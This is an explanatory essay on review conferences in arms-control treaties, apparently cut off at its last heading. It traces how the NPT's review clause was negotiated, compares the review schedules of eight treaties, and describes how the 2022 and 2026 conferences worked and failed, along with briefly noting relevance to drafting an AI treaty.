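# Review conferences in arms-control treaties, and what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests for an AI treaty

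## What a review conference is and why treaties provide for one

The eleventh review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in New York in 2026 without agreeing on a substantive text. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four drafts in four weeks and did not submit the last one for adoption. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), it was the third conference in a row to end without agreement, though the treaty continued to bind its parties.

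A review conference is a periodic meeting at which the states parties to a treaty (the states it legally binds) examine how the treaty is working and what should follow. Under one paragraph of Article VIII of the NPT, the parties meet to "review the operation of this Treaty" to assure that its purposes and provisions "are being realized". Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, in a 2023 explainer for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), divides this into two tasks. The parties assess how far they have carried out the treaty and the promises of earlier conferences, and they try to agree on a programme for the years ahead. If they agree, they adopt a text as the conference's final document.

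People drafting treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the NPT's review clause. Like the NPT's negotiators in the 1960s, they are writing rules for a technology whose course nobody can predict.

A review conference can look like other treaty meetings, such as a conference of the parties. Many treaties have this regular governing meeting, often held yearly, to make routine decisions on matters such as budgets and procedures. The NPT does not, and its five-yearly review conference is the only regular meeting of all its parties apart from the sessions that prepare for it. The conference therefore handles much of the business that parties to other treaties would settle elsewhere.

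An amendment conference can change the treaty's text. Under the NPT, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. Adoption is much harder, because it takes a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An adopted amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Delegations at the first review conference, in 1975, generally agreed that theirs was not an amendment conference. Many said so explicitly, partly to fend off three protocols on disarmament and security guarantees that other delegations wanted to attach to the treaty. Mohamed Shaker (1980), an Egyptian diplomat who had sat in on the negotiations, regretted this restriction in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He thought that a conference without authority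 to examine amendments had lost much of its reason to exist.

Other treaties separate review from revision less clearly. *Arms-control treaties*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin by Georges Delcoigne, Rossi and Veenendaal, points out that the Antarctic Treaty's clause for a conference "to review the operation of the Treaty" is in practice a clause for revising it. They call the difference one of degree, since a review helps the parties reach the objectives they agreed on, while a revision can change the objectives. They place the NPT among the first multilateral arms-control agreements to treat the two separately. The treaties on seabed weapons, biological weapons and environmental modification followed it.

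The NPT also provided for one extension conference. Article X gave the treaty an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* that such a conference could not impose new substantive conditions. The conference met in 1995, combined with that year's regular review. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, treats review and extension as separate tasks of one meeting.

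### The treaty under review

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states and have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they got two undertakings. Article IV protects their right to civil nuclear energy and commits parties to cooperate in developing it if they are able to. Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Diplomats therefore speak of three pillars (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use), and the reviews cover all three.

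The promise not to acquire nuclear weapons comes with safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are compulsory only for the non-nuclear-weapon states. In January 1968 Fred Mulley, speaking for Britain, defended this as logical, since it would be absurd to check for diversion to weapons in states that the treaty allows to make them. He conceded that other countries had a fair complaint about discrimination, and recalled that Britain had offered the month before to accept safeguards voluntarily. His speech is in the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968) of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty.

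Article VI has no comparable machinery. It provides for no inspectors and sets no deadline, and its wording is softer than several delegations wanted. Alva Myrdal of Sweden described what had been dropped in February 1968, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixty-Third Meeting* (1968). Mexico had proposed that the parties negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" and commit to arriving at further agreements, but the draft kept neither element. Myrdal accepted part of the reasoning, since a state can hardly bind itself in law to reach an agreement that also depends on others. But the softer wording left the non-nuclear-weapon states relying on a duty whose performance is very hard to measure.

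The United Nations now counts 191 parties to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A review conference has little influence over such states. The rules of the 1975 conference let countries that had not signed the treaty apply to attend as observers, who could submit their views in writing but not speak. Argentina, Brazil, Israel and South Africa attended on those terms. Pakistan found them unacceptable and stayed away. Shaker thought the rule was a mistake because these governments most needed to hear the case for the treaty and to answer it.

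### Why put a review into a treaty at all

International law has two principles for dealing with outdated treaties, but neither is much use here. One requires states to perform in good faith what they have agreed to. The other releases a state when circumstances change fundamentally, but the test is strict. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Delcoigne and colleagues describe review and revision clauses as a middle ground. These clauses give the parties a fixed occasion to adapt how they apply a treaty without breaking it or negotiating a new one.

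Governments want review conferences partly because they sign treaties without knowing facts that matter to them. In 1968 nobody could say which states would join the NPT or how well its safeguards would work. The superpowers had produced a text for the safeguards article only that January. Switzerland said it could join only if most of the countries likely to possess nuclear weapons joined too. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says that Italy, West Germany and other West European states doubted the treaty would halt the spread of weapons and did not want to stay bound while others armed themselves with impunity.

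The second worry was that technology would change. Italy's delegate warned in October 1967 that a treaty without a time limit would put future generations in an "iron corset", which might burst as conditions changed. The nuclear age was then barely twenty-five years old, and the next twenty-five years seemed likely to bring at least as much change. One assumption in the treaty itself dated quickly. Article V provides for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation, but no state uses such explosions today.

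The unequal timing of the obligations mattered more than either. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the option of nuclear weapons on the day the treaty binds it, while what the nuclear-weapon states give in return depends on future negotiations. Myrdal asked how countries like hers could enter "an interminable obligation" to stay non-nuclear if the others went on building up their arsenals. Mulley, who was from a nuclear-weapon state, also said the treaty would not last without some progress in disarmament. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show that American intelligence analysts reported strong unhappiness in Italy in 1968 over the "second-class status" of the non-nuclear nations. A review at least requires the nuclear-weapon states to account for their conduct at a known date.

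Myrdal also argued for regular reviews because the NPT's rules would make amendments very difficult to obtain. Reviews, she said, would ease "a very tight situation". On that view, parties have a greater need for a forum to discuss a treaty's problems when the treaty is hard to change.

### Who asked for the NPT's clause

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament and co-chaired it. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries, according to the U.S. State Department, though France refused to take part. The two superpowers wrote the drafts, which the other members tried to improve.

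The first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to include a review clause was the American one of 17 August 1965. It allowed for a conference to review the treaty's operation, at a date and place that two-thirds of the parties would fix. The American delegate said the clause was included partly because so many governments wanted the treaty to bring progress in halting and reducing nuclear stocks. The Soviet draft of the following month had an amendment procedure but no review clause. Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) suggested combining amendment and review, and the identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 covered both in one article. They provided for a single review conference, in Geneva, five years after the treaty entered into force.

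Italy wanted parties to have a right to withdraw from the treaty after that conference, and in the summer of 1967 its embassy in Washington proposed three versions of this right. Two required no reasons. The third let a party leave if it judged that the treaty's purposes or provisions were not being fulfilled. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records the American objections that such a right would in effect turn the NPT into a five-year treaty and that Moscow would never accept it.

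The American official Robert Kranich explained a subtler objection, the "eight months pregnant" argument, to the Italian counsellor Rinaldo Petrignani, who said he had never quite understood it before. The treaty forbids making nuclear weapons but not preparing to make them. A party may run power reactors and stockpile plutonium, and safeguards will detect nothing until someone diverts material. If governments could leave the treaty in five years, they would start preparing, if only because they feared their neighbours were doing so.

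In its paper, the United States offered Italy the review conference instead of an exit. Parties that wanted changes could discuss them there and then propose amendments. The United States used the argument again in March 1968, when it opposed an Italian plan for a treaty renewable every twenty-five years with a right to leave at each renewal. Its delegate said that periodic review already provided flexibility, which was one of Italy's aims. I think this argument best explains the American interest in the clause, although it had an obvious weakness, since each nuclear-weapon state could veto any amendment. Italy and its allies did win a concession on duration, as the superpowers gave up their preference for an unlimited treaty and accepted a first term of twenty-five years.

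Meanwhile other delegations were asking for more than one review. Burma raised the idea in October 1967, and Romania soon proposed a compulsory conference every five years to examine how the parties were carrying out their obligations. Italy later proposed much the same, but wanted the conferences to deal with disputes and violations as well. In a telegram to its mission at NATO, the U.S. State Department described a looser version that it hoped to press the Soviets to accept, under which further conferences would be held only if a majority of parties asked for them. Sweden's proposal of February 1968 also left further conferences to a majority, and its wording went into the treaty. The American delegate welcomed the freedom to wait six, seven or eight years if nobody felt a need to meet sooner. Spain complained that each conference would now take complicated diplomacy to arrange.

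The State Department's version also included a preparatory commission, made up of the nuclear-weapon states and the non-nuclear-weapon parties on the IAEA's board. The treaty omitted this commission and did not specify who would convene the first conference. The parties had to improvise a preparatory committee in 1974, drawing its members from the IAEA's board and the Geneva disarmament committee.

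Under the drafts, the conference would review the "purposes and provisions" of the treaty. Mulley, speaking for Britain, wanted the text to name the preamble, the statement of aims that precedes the articles. He argued that the preamble went further than Article VI and declared an intention to end the nuclear arms race at the earliest possible date. Sweden and others supported him, and the final text refers to "the purposes of the Preamble". Any party is therefore entitled to judge the nuclear-weapon states against aims that are broader than their obligations.

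Nigeria proposed that a majority of the signatory states should adopt the review conference's findings. The United States replied that any group of parties could make its collective view known without such a rule. The proposal went no further. Myrdal had already asked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament what would happen if a review's verdict was unsatisfactory. She suggested that if the nuclear-weapon states had blatantly disregarded the treaty's aims, other parties might come to regard that as one of the "extraordinary events" that entitle a state to withdraw under Article X. The final text of Article VIII specifies no consequence for such a verdict.

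## How treaties fix the dates of their reviews

The NPT's review clause requires only one conference, which "shall be held in Geneva" five years after the treaty's entry into force. After that, a majority of the parties "may obtain" further conferences at "intervals of five years" by sending a proposal to the depositary governments (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, now Russia), which keep the treaty's official records. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs provides the wording on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

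If the parties had done nothing after 1975, the treaty would not have had a second conference. A request would now need the support of 96 of the 191 parties. The clause also does not specify how long a conference lasts, who prepares it or what happens if the parties miss a date.

The parties made the conferences regular through practice. Tariq Rauf, an official delegate from 1987 to 2019, describes the procedure in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021). Until 1995, one or more of the depositary governments sponsored a resolution in the UN General Assembly to convene each conference. In 1995 the parties decided to keep meeting every five years, so the depositaries no longer had to take the lead. After that, the country that had supplied the last president usually sponsored a resolution to start preparations for the next conference. Sri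 Lanka did so in 1996, and the Assembly set the first session of the Preparatory Committee for April 1997. The committee then chose the dates of the conference, 24 April to 19 May 2000.

The NPT's Preparatory Committee still picks the exact days. Its *Décision concernant les dates et le lieu de la Conférence d'examen* (2025) set the 2026 conference for 27 April to 22 May, less than a year in advance. Rauf stresses that the conferences belong to the parties, who adopt the rules and cover the costs, although the General Assembly's role can make them look like UN meetings.

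### Eight clauses compared

Later treaties adapted the NPT's review clause. The table shows what each treaty's text requires, in the order the treaties opened for signature. Practice sometimes differs from the text.

| Treaty and clause | First review | Later reviews | New science and technology | Early review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Art. VIII(3) | Five years after entry into force | At five-year intervals, if a majority of parties asks | Not mentioned | No provision |
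| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. XII | Five years after entry into force | No provision | **Required** | **Yes**, for the first review, if a majority asks |
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977), Art. VIII | Five years after entry into force | At least five years apart, if a majority asks; after ten years without one, the depositary must consult the parties | Not mentioned | No provision |
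| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1981), Art. 8(3) | At any party's request, if ten years pass after entry into force without a conference on amendments or new protocols | The first review may consider whether to provide for another | Not mentioned | Not for a review, though a majority of at least 18 parties can call an amendment conference at any time |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Art. VIII(22) | Within a year after the fifth anniversary of entry into force, and again within a year after the tenth | Every five years, unless the parties decide otherwise | **Required** | **Yes**, if the parties so decide |
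| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Art. VIII | Ten years after entry into force, unless a majority decides otherwise | At ten-year intervals, if the parties' annual conference so decides | **Required** | **Yes**, if the parties so decide |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Art. 12 | Five years after entry into force | At the request of one or more parties, at least five years apart | Not mentioned | No provision |
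| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Art. 8(4) | After five years in force | Every six years, unless the parties agree otherwise | Not mentioned | Only if the parties agree to change the interval |

All eight treaties count the date of their first review from entry into force. This makes sense for a review of how a treaty operates, but it also means that slow ratification delays the review. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because each of 44 named states must ratify it. The ten-year period before its first review has therefore never begun, and its review clause cannot help with the missing ratifications that have held the treaty up.

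The most important rule for later reviews is the one that applies if governments do nothing. Under the NPT's original wording, no conference is held, so a state that wants to avoid scrutiny gains from delay. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reviews "shall be convened" every five years "unless otherwise decided upon", so such a state has to persuade others to cancel a meeting. The nuclear prohibition treaty has the same default as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with reviews every six years.

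The number of states needed to call a conference also varies. The Mine Ban Convention lets a single party request a further review once five years have passed since the last one. The Environmental Modification Convention, which bans the hostile use of techniques such as weather modification, lets a majority call a conference, as the NPT does, but it also has a fallback, described in UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. After ten years without a conference, the depositary must ask all the parties whether they want one. A conference is held if a third of them or ten, whichever is fewer, say yes. In any treaty with more than thirty parties, that means ten states. The fallback therefore protects a minority that wants a review only if the minority includes at least ten states.

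The Biological Weapons Convention has the barest text on review dates. Article XII, which UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes in full, provides for only one conference. Yet UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the same article as providing for a review "every five years". Similarly, the United Nations background page for the 2026 NPT conference says that the treaty's Article VIII "envisages" a review every five years. Both summaries fairly describe what the parties do, but someone drafting a new treaty from them would miss how little the texts guarantee.

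### What the reviews must examine

The NPT gives its conferences only the general task of reviewing the treaty's operation against its preamble and provisions. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention repeats this almost word for word, but also requires its conference to consider the negotiations on chemical weapons, which were then unfinished, and to take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties have similar instructions on scientific and technological developments. The NPT has none, even though its negotiators worried a good deal about changes in technology. Its conferences may discuss such changes, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

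Some review clauses direct attention to a particular weak spot in the treaty. The Environmental Modification Convention, as reproduced by UN Documents, requires the conference to examine whether the central ban is effective in eliminating the dangers of hostile use. The first paragraph of the test-ban treaty's review clause keeps open an old dispute by letting any party ask the conference to consider permitting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Permission would require an amendment that rules out any military benefit. *Article VIII*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary that sets out the American position, says that the United States opposed every attempt to write an exception into the treaty's basic ban and foresaw no way of excluding military benefits. Leaving the question to a future review let both sides sign, but it also created a standing agenda item that one side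 thought hopeless.

### The conference due in 2020

The parties had scheduled the tenth NPT review for 27 April to 22 May 2020 in New York. When the COVID-19 pandemic spread that March, they moved it to January 2021 and then to August 2021. In February 2021, Rauf expected more trouble and suggested holding the conference in Vienna in 2022, partly because he thought the atmosphere there was better for compromise. The conference did not meet in August 2021 or on its next date, in January 2022. It met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022, and its official papers still carry the number 2020.

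The treaty has no rule on postponement, so nobody was in breach, and the parties' obligations continued as before. But the delay brought a new dispute into the conference. By August 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine and occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Russia's objection to language about the plant prevented agreement. A conference in the spring of 2020 might well have failed over something else, since the 2015 conference had failed over the Middle East.

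The chemical convention's schedule looks firmer by comparison. *Preparing for Success at the Fifth Review Conference of the CWC* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts a conference every five years from 2003. The stricter clause doesn't deserve all the credit, however, because the reviews fell in 2018 and 2023, on either side of the worst of the pandemic, so its wording was never tested in the same way.

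In 2022 the parties tried to recover some of the lost time. The NPT Review Conference's *Decision on the next review cycle* (2022) set the eleventh conference for 2026, with preparatory sessions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. This shortened the cycle from five years to four by dropping the usual pause between a conference and the first preparatory session for the next.

### The next cycle

The parties had to choose the date of their next conference again in May 2026. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the plenary on 21 May, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, set out two options. The parties could hold another four-year cycle and meet in 2030, which would put the conferences back on their original timetable. They would then have to start preparing in 2027, when the Vienna conference centre had only one free slot, in August. Or they could return to a five-year cycle and meet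 in 2031. A group led by the Netherlands proposed meeting in 2030 with one fewer preparatory session, but the proposal did not win consensus.

The parties chose 2031 for the next conference, which will be in New York. The first preparatory session will be in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, the second in Geneva in 2029 and the third in New York in 2030. The timetable will therefore stay a year later than before unless a later conference shortens a cycle again.

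The 2031 meeting will be the twelfth review conference, after nine from 1975 to 2015, the tenth in 2022 and the eleventh in 2026. The president called it the twelfth when he put the decision to the parties on 22 May, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026) calls it the thirteenth in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, a commentator's account of the last day in New York.

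### Short and long intervals

The most obvious arguments for a long interval are money and staff time. According to the VCDNP explainer, an NPT conference lasts four weeks and each of its three preparatory sessions lasts two. That makes ten weeks of meetings per cycle, or an average of two weeks a year over a five-year cycle and two and a half over a four-year one. The parties pay for these meetings themselves and disagree about how to split the bill. In May 2026 the United States asked for a new formula to divide the nuclear-weapon states' share among them, and China replied that the United States should first pay the $420,000 it owed. Diplomats from about 130 states attended the 2026 conference, leaving some sixty parties absent. Nobody has shown that cost kept them away, but a small foreign ministry can hardly send experts to ten weeks of meetings without taking them off other work.

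The parties to a treaty can also reduce the burden of reviews by holding shorter conferences. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 2023 review conference lasted one week. UNIDIR warned beforehand that this would leave little time for detailed discussion, so a shorter conference shifts work to the preparations.

Fatigue is harder to measure. Delegates were back in a preparatory session in July 2023, less than a year after the August 2022 conference failed. At the third session, in 2025, they could not agree on recommendations to the next conference. Even the states that wanted to return to the old timetable in 2026 asked for a preparatory year before the next round began. Still, the length of the cycle does not explain the NPT's recent failures. Its last three conferences came five, seven and four years after the ones before them, and all three failed.

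Governments may need several years to keep a promise to ratify another treaty or negotiate reductions in their arsenals, so reviewers would have little to assess after two. The five-year minimum in the mine-ban and environmental conventions prevents reviews from coming that early. Serious scrutiny begins before the next review conference, though, because delegates also discuss the parties' performance at the preparatory sessions. Under the new NPT timetable, that discussion resumes about twenty-six months after the 2026 conference.

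Rapid technical change is a reason to hold reviews more often. If a treaty is reviewed every ten years, its parties may miss a new technique until it is in wide use. UNODA says that biological science and technology have advanced "exponentially" since 1972, and in such a field even five years is a long time. But a full review conference is poorly suited to following science, and the chemical convention gives much of that task to other bodies. Its parties meet every year, a board of independent scientists advises them, and a special session must normally meet within thirty days if a third of the members support a request for one. The parties can therefore respond to something new without waiting for the five-yearly review.

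The NPT has no annual meeting of that kind, so the interval between its review conferences matters more, especially when a conference fails. The parties last agreed on a substantive text in 2010. The conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed to adopt one, and the next scheduled chance is in 2031, 21 years after the 2010 text.

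## How an NPT review conference runs and decides

The NPT's parties worked out how to run a review conference before the first one in 1975. They have kept many of those arrangements by habit, though they adopt rules of procedure again at each conference. The draft rules for 2026, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), would let a two-thirds majority adopt a final document, but no NPT conference has used this power. In practice a text needs consensus, meaning that no participating state formally objects, and the parties apply this standard from the first preparatory session to the end of the conference.

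### The preparatory meetings

A cycle normally begins with three sessions of the Preparatory Committee, which all parties may attend. Delegates set the conference's dates, draft its rules and a provisional agenda, and settle who will chair it. Since a reform in 1995, they have also had to discuss how the parties are carrying out the treaty and what the conference should recommend. They group this discussion into three clusters, which match the conference's committees.

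The preparatory sessions usually complete their practical work but do not agree on recommendations. The first two sessions are supposed to pass on factual summaries of their discussions, and the last should "make every effort" to agree on recommendations. According to the VCDNP explainer of 2023, no session had adopted a factual summary since 2002, and the parties had never agreed on substantive recommendations. Instead, the chairs publish their own summaries as working papers, which do not bind the parties. Governments do not want to accept wording so early because they cannot trade a concession at the conference if they have already made it at a preparatory session.

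The last session before the 2026 conference followed this pattern. Kimball (2025) reports in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that delegates nearly agreed on a package to strengthen the review process, but disputes among the nuclear states prevented a deal. The session still produced draft rules, a provisional agenda and a division of topics among the committees.

The parties choose the conference's officers through three groups that date from the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The Western group nominates the chair of the first preparatory session, the East European group the chair of the second, and the non-aligned group the chair of the third and the president of the conference. The presidency rotates among the non-aligned group's African, Asian and Latin American members. By custom, no representative of a nuclear-weapon state holds any of these posts. The groups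 are becoming outdated, because many East European states now belong to NATO and the European Union and coordinate their positions there. The groups also have no deadline for nominations, so rivalry within a group can leave a president or chair with little time to consult governments beforehand.

### The first week

The conference opens by electing its officers and adopting its rules and agenda. The wording of the agenda helps decide which past promises the parties must answer for. The central item on the 2026 draft agenda, for example, was to review the treaty while taking into account the decisions of 1995, the final document of 2000 and the conclusions of 2010. A state that no longer liked one of those texts would have had a reason to object before the review began. Disagreement over the agenda paralysed the 2005 conference and a preparatory session in 2007.

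Electing officers can also cause disputes. The draft rules provide for 34 vice-presidents, who sit with the president and the committee chairs on a General Committee that helps run the conference. Flatoff and Kimball call the vice-presidencies largely ceremonial, yet when the non-aligned group nominated Iran for one in 2026, the United States led a lengthy objection on the first day. The rules allowed a secret ballot, but according to a machine-made summary on the website Citizen Portal, Viet, the conference's president, said the objectors agreed to "disassociate themselves from the decision" rather than force a vote.

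The general debate follows and lasts three to five days. Ministers and heads of delegation set out their governments' aims, and other delegations may answer under a right of reply. Nobody negotiates a text at this stage. The president and the committee chairs learn what each government wants, or at least what it is willing to ask for in public.

### Committees and drafts

At the end of the first week, the work moves to three main committees. Main Committee I deals with disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none). Main Committee II covers non-proliferation, safeguards and regional issues. Main Committee III covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy and most of what remains. The early conferences had two committees, until the parties separated disarmament from non-proliferation in 1985.

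Each committee may set up a subsidiary body for topics that need closer attention. One subsidiary body usually discusses the next steps in disarmament, and another discusses the Middle East. The third covers topics such as withdrawal from the treaty or how to reform the reviews. Non-governmental observers may watch the main committees but not the subsidiary bodies.

The committees work from statements and working papers that states submit. After about a week the chairs turn these into draft reports, and delegates have roughly another week to agree on them. Agreed reports would go to the president by the end of the third week. A Drafting Committee could then edit them into one document without changing their substance.

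The process usually breaks down in the main committees. According to a 2023 VCDNP account, no main committee had adopted a substantive report since 2000. None did so in 2026 either. Delegates sometimes come close, especially on peaceful uses, but a government that agrees to that text in the third week can no longer trade its agreement for better language on disarmament in the fourth. The committees therefore adopt procedural reports, and their chairs forward the disputed drafts to the president.

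Viet tried to get ahead of this problem in 2026. He released a draft of the whole outcome, called Draft Zero, on 6 May, midway through the second week, whereas in 2022 delegates had no comparable text until the final week. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, explains that Viet wanted the committees to negotiate on this draft instead of repeating national positions. The delegates turned their national positions into amendments. Viet issued a revision on 13 May and another at the end of the third week. (He later counted four versions in all, apparently leaving out Draft Zero, while Flatoff and Kimball count five.)

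On the Monday of the last week, Viet invited comments on the second revision one paragraph at a time, beginning with the preamble. After two full plenary sessions, delegates had not finished the 19 paragraphs of the preamble, which was probably the easier part, and another 93 remained. Elbahtimy thinks going paragraph by paragraph was itself a problem. Most governments care strongly about a few issues and need to trade a concession on one for a gain on another, which they cannot do while looking at a single paragraph. The next day Viet moved the talks into closed meetings without broadcasts or outside observers.

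In the last week, presidents can also consult the most worried governments separately or ask a delegate to settle one disputed passage. Some have invited 15 to 25 influential or representative states to bargain over the main issues or the entire document. A group of that size can reach deals that 130 delegations cannot, but excluded states complain that they see the result too late to change it.

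### The last plenary

The president normally presents a final draft for adoption on the last day. Under the draft rules, the president determines whether there is consensus and puts questions to the vote, but remains under the authority of the conference. The rules don't give the president the sole right to make proposals, but after weeks of all revisions going through the president's office, delegations expect the final text to come from there too.

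Tabling a text (formally submitting it for a decision) puts pressure on any government that still objects. Elbahtimy calls it one of the president's most formidable levers, because the objecting government must then block the draft in front of every other party. Delegations spend part of the last day trying to avoid having to do this or to shift the blame.

This tactic has not worked recently. Wan (2026) notes in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the presidents in 2015 and 2022 submitted their final drafts, but the objectors blocked them anyway. In 2015 the United States said it regretted that it could not support the text and blamed states for showing no flexibility over a planned conference on the Middle East. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock over a single regional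 issue.

In 2026 the dispute was over a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme, which was still in square brackets in the last draft, the usual sign of disputed text. Viet could have tabled a version that Iran would reject or one that the United States would reject, and his choice would have determined which state took the blame. He withheld the document. He said afterwards that he wanted to stay neutral and that nobody had blocked consensus because there had been none. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes this as a choice not to force a public confrontation.

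Withholding the draft protected the objectors but obscured why the talks failed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), published the next day, reported that nobody yet knew exactly why. The American delegate complained that states had not had the chance to join a consensus, and the Russian delegate also regretted that Viet had not tabled the draft.

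According to the United Nations, the US delegate then tried to save seven paragraphs on improving the review process by proposing to move them into a separate decision. Japan supported him, but Russia rejected the idea and China objected to selecting one part of a package. Chatham House says Iran opposed it too. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either. The proposals for better reviews therefore failed along with the text on Iran, although few delegations had been arguing about them that day.

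### What consensus means

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, distinguish consensus from unanimity in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A unanimous vote requires everyone who votes to vote yes, while consensus requires only that nobody formally objects or asks for a vote. A government can therefore let a text through while disliking much of it.

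Two cases from other negotiations show how consensus differs from a unanimous vote or overwhelming support. In 2018, states reviewing the UN's programme against illicit small arms voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition, then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none. Although the final vote was unanimous, the document did not have consensus in the strict sense because some paragraphs had gone to a vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft Arms Trade Treaty. Some delegations wondered whether the overwhelming support for the draft might still count as consensus, but the conference's president ruled that it did not. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

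A state can let a text pass and still put its reservations on record. In 2013 France and Britain joined the consensus on a General Assembly resolution about disarmament and development, then said they doubted the "symbiotic" link it described between the two. A state can go further and dissociate itself from a passage or the whole document, to signal that it does not consider itself bound by the commitments there. In July 2025 the United States let a UN working group adopt its final report on the security of information technology but dissociated itself from four passages, objecting to references to gender and the UN's development goals.

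Dissociation preserves an agreement, though Ebo and Prizeman warn that it can encourage states to accept only the parts of a text they like. They add that treaty reviews still often adopt their outcomes without any statements of dissociation. Dissociation helps a government that objects to words in a text, but not one that wants words added. In 2026 Iran might have let the disputed paragraph pass and then dissociated itself from it, but if Viet had dropped the paragraph, the United States could only have complained that it was missing.

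Governments also fight over wording because it can shape later negotiations. Diplomats treat text adopted by consensus as "agreed language", which later meetings can reuse without renegotiating it. Text that passed by a vote, or from which a state dissociated itself, is less likely to count as agreed language. A government may therefore argue for hours over a single weak sentence, especially if it expects others to quote it for the next twenty years. But Ebo and Prizeman report that states now regard much of the older agreed language on nuclear disarmament as out of date or unacceptable, so NPT delegates find it harder to fall back on earlier texts.

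### The voting rule

Rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026 asks delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail and a matter comes up for a vote, the president must wait 48 hours and use that time to seek general agreement. After that the conference may vote. A proposal passes if it meets two conditions:

- two-thirds of the representatives present and voting support it;
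- those supporters make up at least a majority of all the states participating in the conference.

Rule 30 counts only yes and no votes as voting, so abstentions make the two-thirds condition easier to meet. They don't help meet the second condition, that a majority of participating states vote yes, which the VCDNP explainer leaves out. If 130 states take part, as in 2026, and 90 of them vote yes or no while the rest abstain or stay away, two-thirds of the votes is 60, but a majority of participants is 66. A vote of 60 to 30 fails, while a vote of 66 to 24 passes.

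| States voting yes or no | Two-thirds of the votes | Majority of 130 participants | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 66 | Cannot pass |
| 90 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| 99 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 130 | 87 | 66 | 87 |

The second condition stops a small group from adopting a text while most delegations abstain. It matters only when turnout is low, because two-thirds of 99 votes is already 66, a majority of the 130 states. If all 130 vote, 44 opponents can defeat a proposal. The rule gives the five nuclear-weapon states no veto, so they could not defeat a proposal by themselves.

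Procedural questions need only a simple majority of those voting. If delegates disagree about whether a question is procedural, the president decides, and the ruling stands unless a majority overturns it. A president with majority support could therefore settle a dispute over an agenda quickly. The VCDNP explainer says the parties had never voted on procedure either, even during the disputes of 2005 and 2007. They came closest to voting on substance in 1995, when the treaty required a decision on its extension and they seriously discussed a vote.

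Timing is one practical obstacle to a vote. Viet issued his last draft at midnight as the final day began. If someone had asked for a vote at once, the 48 hours would have run until the end of Saturday, more than a day after the conference closed. To keep a vote possible, a president would have to declare the search for consensus over by the Wednesday, when most delegations are still holding back their final concessions. The rules do not define what it means to exhaust all efforts, so the president must judge when that has happened.

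### Why the parties avoid a vote

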